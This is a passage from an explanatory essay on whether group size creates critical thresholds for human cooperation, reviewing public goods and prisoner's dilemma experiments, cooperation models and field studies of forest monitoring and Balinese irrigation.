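Larger groups were more cooperative in the public goods game and less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. The evidence for the increase (p = 0.0002) is much stronger than for the decrease (p = 0.04).

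A player's loss from cooperating does not depend on group size in either game, so the linear model predicts that group size has no effect. In the public goods game, full cooperation leaves each player with 20 cents in groups of four and $2 in groups of 40, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the amount is 30 cents at both sizes.

People who care about the group's total earnings would be more willing to contribute in the larger public goods groups. Barcelo and Capraro consider a simple version of a model by Charness and Rabin, in which players give a weight s to their own payoff and 1 − s to the total. Contributing one unit costs the player 1 − r/n and raises the total by r − 1, so the player contributes if

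(1 − s)(r − 1) > s(1 − r/n)

With r/n = 0.5 and s = 0.9, this condition holds in groups of more than 11, so the player has a critical group size but contributes above it instead of below it. Players who care more or less about the total have different critical sizes, so average contributions across many people would rise smoothly with group size. If r is fixed instead, the right-hand side hardly changes once n is much larger than r, which fits the small effect of group size between 20 and 60 members. The model predicts no effect of group size in the prisoner's dilemma, so it does not explain the decline there.

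Barcelo and Capraro favour another model, the cooperative equilibrium, in which players forecast what they would earn if everyone set out to cooperate but some might drop out. The model correctly predicts the direction of both effects, but the data contradict the sharp thresholds it implies. For the payoffs in the experiment, it predicts no contributions to the public good in groups of four and positive contributions in groups of five or more. In fact, people in groups of four contributed 39% of their endowment. The model also predicts that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma vanishes at four players, but 26% of players in groups of 11 cooperated.

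### A peak at fifteen members

Many goods grow more valuable with each contributor only up to a limit. In *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, Capraro and Barcelo (2015) expected medium-sized groups to cooperate most when a good has such a limit. They recruited 1,195 people online for groups of 12 different sizes, from 3 to 100. Each cooperator gave up 10 cents. The first ten cooperators in a group each added 5 cents to everyone's payoff, and any others added nothing.

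Capraro and Barcelo found that cooperation was highest in groups of 15. In their separate straight-line fits, each additional member raised cooperation by 1.9 percentage points in groups of up to 15 and lowered it by 0.18 points from 15 upwards.

The break between the two slopes was placed at 15 members because cooperation peaked there, which exaggerates both slopes. With about 100 people at each group size, the standard error of each cooperation rate is up to five percentage points. The highest of 12 such rates would typically be about eight points above their average even if group size had no effect. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the estimated rise of about 23 points between 3 and 15 members, but the location of the peak is uncertain. A single quadratic curve fitted to all the sizes showed no significant effect of group size.

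Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, tested whether the peak moves with the limit by having contributions stop adding value after ten cooperators for some participants and after 20 for others. Each participant made one decision at each of eight group sizes, from 40 down to 5, and learned the results only at the end. Of the 200 people recruited, 107 completed all the decisions.

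Cooperation rose slightly with group size, without a peak, and changing the limit had no detectable effect. For someone with a 20% chance of cooperating in a group of five, the fitted trend implies a 31% chance in a group of 40. However, everyone played in the largest group first and the smallest last, with two weeks between decisions, so a gradual loss of enthusiasm would produce the same trend. About half of the participants defected at every size and nearly a tenth always cooperated, so most people did not change their choice with group size.

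### From three players to four

The closest thing to a measured threshold comes from repeated games in very small groups. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2025) randomly formed groups of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. The games lasted a minute on average, and players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment.

In the basic version, players earned points at a rate of 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected. A lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator earned 6. These payoffs were the same at every group size, so cooperation under grim trigger required no more patience in a group of nine than in a pair. Cooperating was riskier in larger groups, though, because more people could defect.

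Across all the payoff versions, average cooperation fell smoothly from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Full cooperation disappeared more suddenly. In pairs and groups of three, everyone cooperated for a substantial share of the time, but in groups of four or more this rarely or never happened.

Some of this contrast is arithmetic. If each player independently cooperated half the time, everyone would cooperate 25% of the time in pairs, 13% in groups of three, 6% in groups of four and 0.2% in groups of nine. A smooth decline in individual cooperation can therefore look like a collapse when the measure is how often everyone cooperates.

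The effect of practice is harder to explain this way. Each participant played 21 games. Between the first seven and the last seven, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 points in groups of three, but did not improve in groups of four or more. Practice therefore widened the gap between small and large groups, as it would if there were a threshold between three and four. Differences between participants are unlikely to explain this, because the same people played in groups of different sizes.

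Four is not a special group size in the theory. Grim trigger is worthwhile only if the other players are likely enough to start by cooperating. For the basic payoffs, Martinez-Martinez and Normann's formula gives the following minimum probabilities.

| Group size n | Minimum chance that each other player cooperates |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 6 | 28% |
| 9 | 45% |

The barrier rises steadily, as does the fraction of reciprocators needed to start cooperation in an evolving population. Doubt about the other players is a plausible reason for the failures in larger groups, as it was in Duffy and Xie's experiment. Martinez-Martinez and Normann also cite a similar study by Boczoń and colleagues, in which communication improved coordination.

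Other experiments partly support a break at these small sizes. Huck and colleagues summed up their results on competition between firms as "two are few and four are many". But Barcelo and Capraro describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma by Grujić and colleagues in which pairs cooperated more than groups of three, and groups of three, four and five did not differ significantly. That result would put the break after two players instead of three.

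The effect of group size also depends on the payoffs and available choices. When Martinez-Martinez and Normann raised a lone defector's earnings from 18 to 22, group size no longer had a significant effect. When they let players choose any level of cooperation between zero and full, cooperation was much lower overall, and each additional member reduced it by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 4.7 when players had only two options. Four is therefore not a general limit on human cooperation, even if it is a critical size in the basic game.

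### Forests and irrigation

In the field, group size is rarely assigned at random. People may form larger groups to tackle harder tasks or to protect more valuable resources, and cooperative groups may attract more members. A correlation between group size and cooperation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that size affects cooperation.

Capraro and Barcelo report that most field studies find the most cooperation in medium-sized groups. They cite similar evidence that medium-sized university research groups tend to do the best research. A 2013 field study by Yang and colleagues looked at groups of households that monitor the Wolong Nature Reserve in Sichuan, China. According to Barcelo and Capraro, each household put in the most effort in medium-sized groups.

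This pattern points to a best group size rather than a critical one, because effort can decline on both sides of its peak without collapsing. The pattern also does not support the claim that smaller groups always cooperate more. Members of real groups can talk to one another and put pressure on those who do too little, and Capraro and Barcelo suggest that such enforcement may favour medium-sized groups.

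Research on irrigation in Bali comes closer to the language of phase transitions. Farmers there share water through local associations called subaks. In *Averting evolutionary suicide from the tragedy of the commons*, Lansing, Chung and colleagues (2021) propose a system of equations to predict when free-riding overwhelms cooperation. In the extreme case, called "evolutionary suicide", selfish behaviour destroys the shared good everyone depends on. Using survey data from 20 subaks, the researchers identify several regimes with correlated responses to environmental threats.

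These regimes are a kind of phase, but finding them does not establish a transition, because researchers can find communities in different regimes without observing any of them move from one to another. With 20 subaks, it would also be hard to separate the effect of group size from differences in water supply, terrain and local rules. A shift between regimes would reveal a critical group size only if a change in the number of farmers had caused it.
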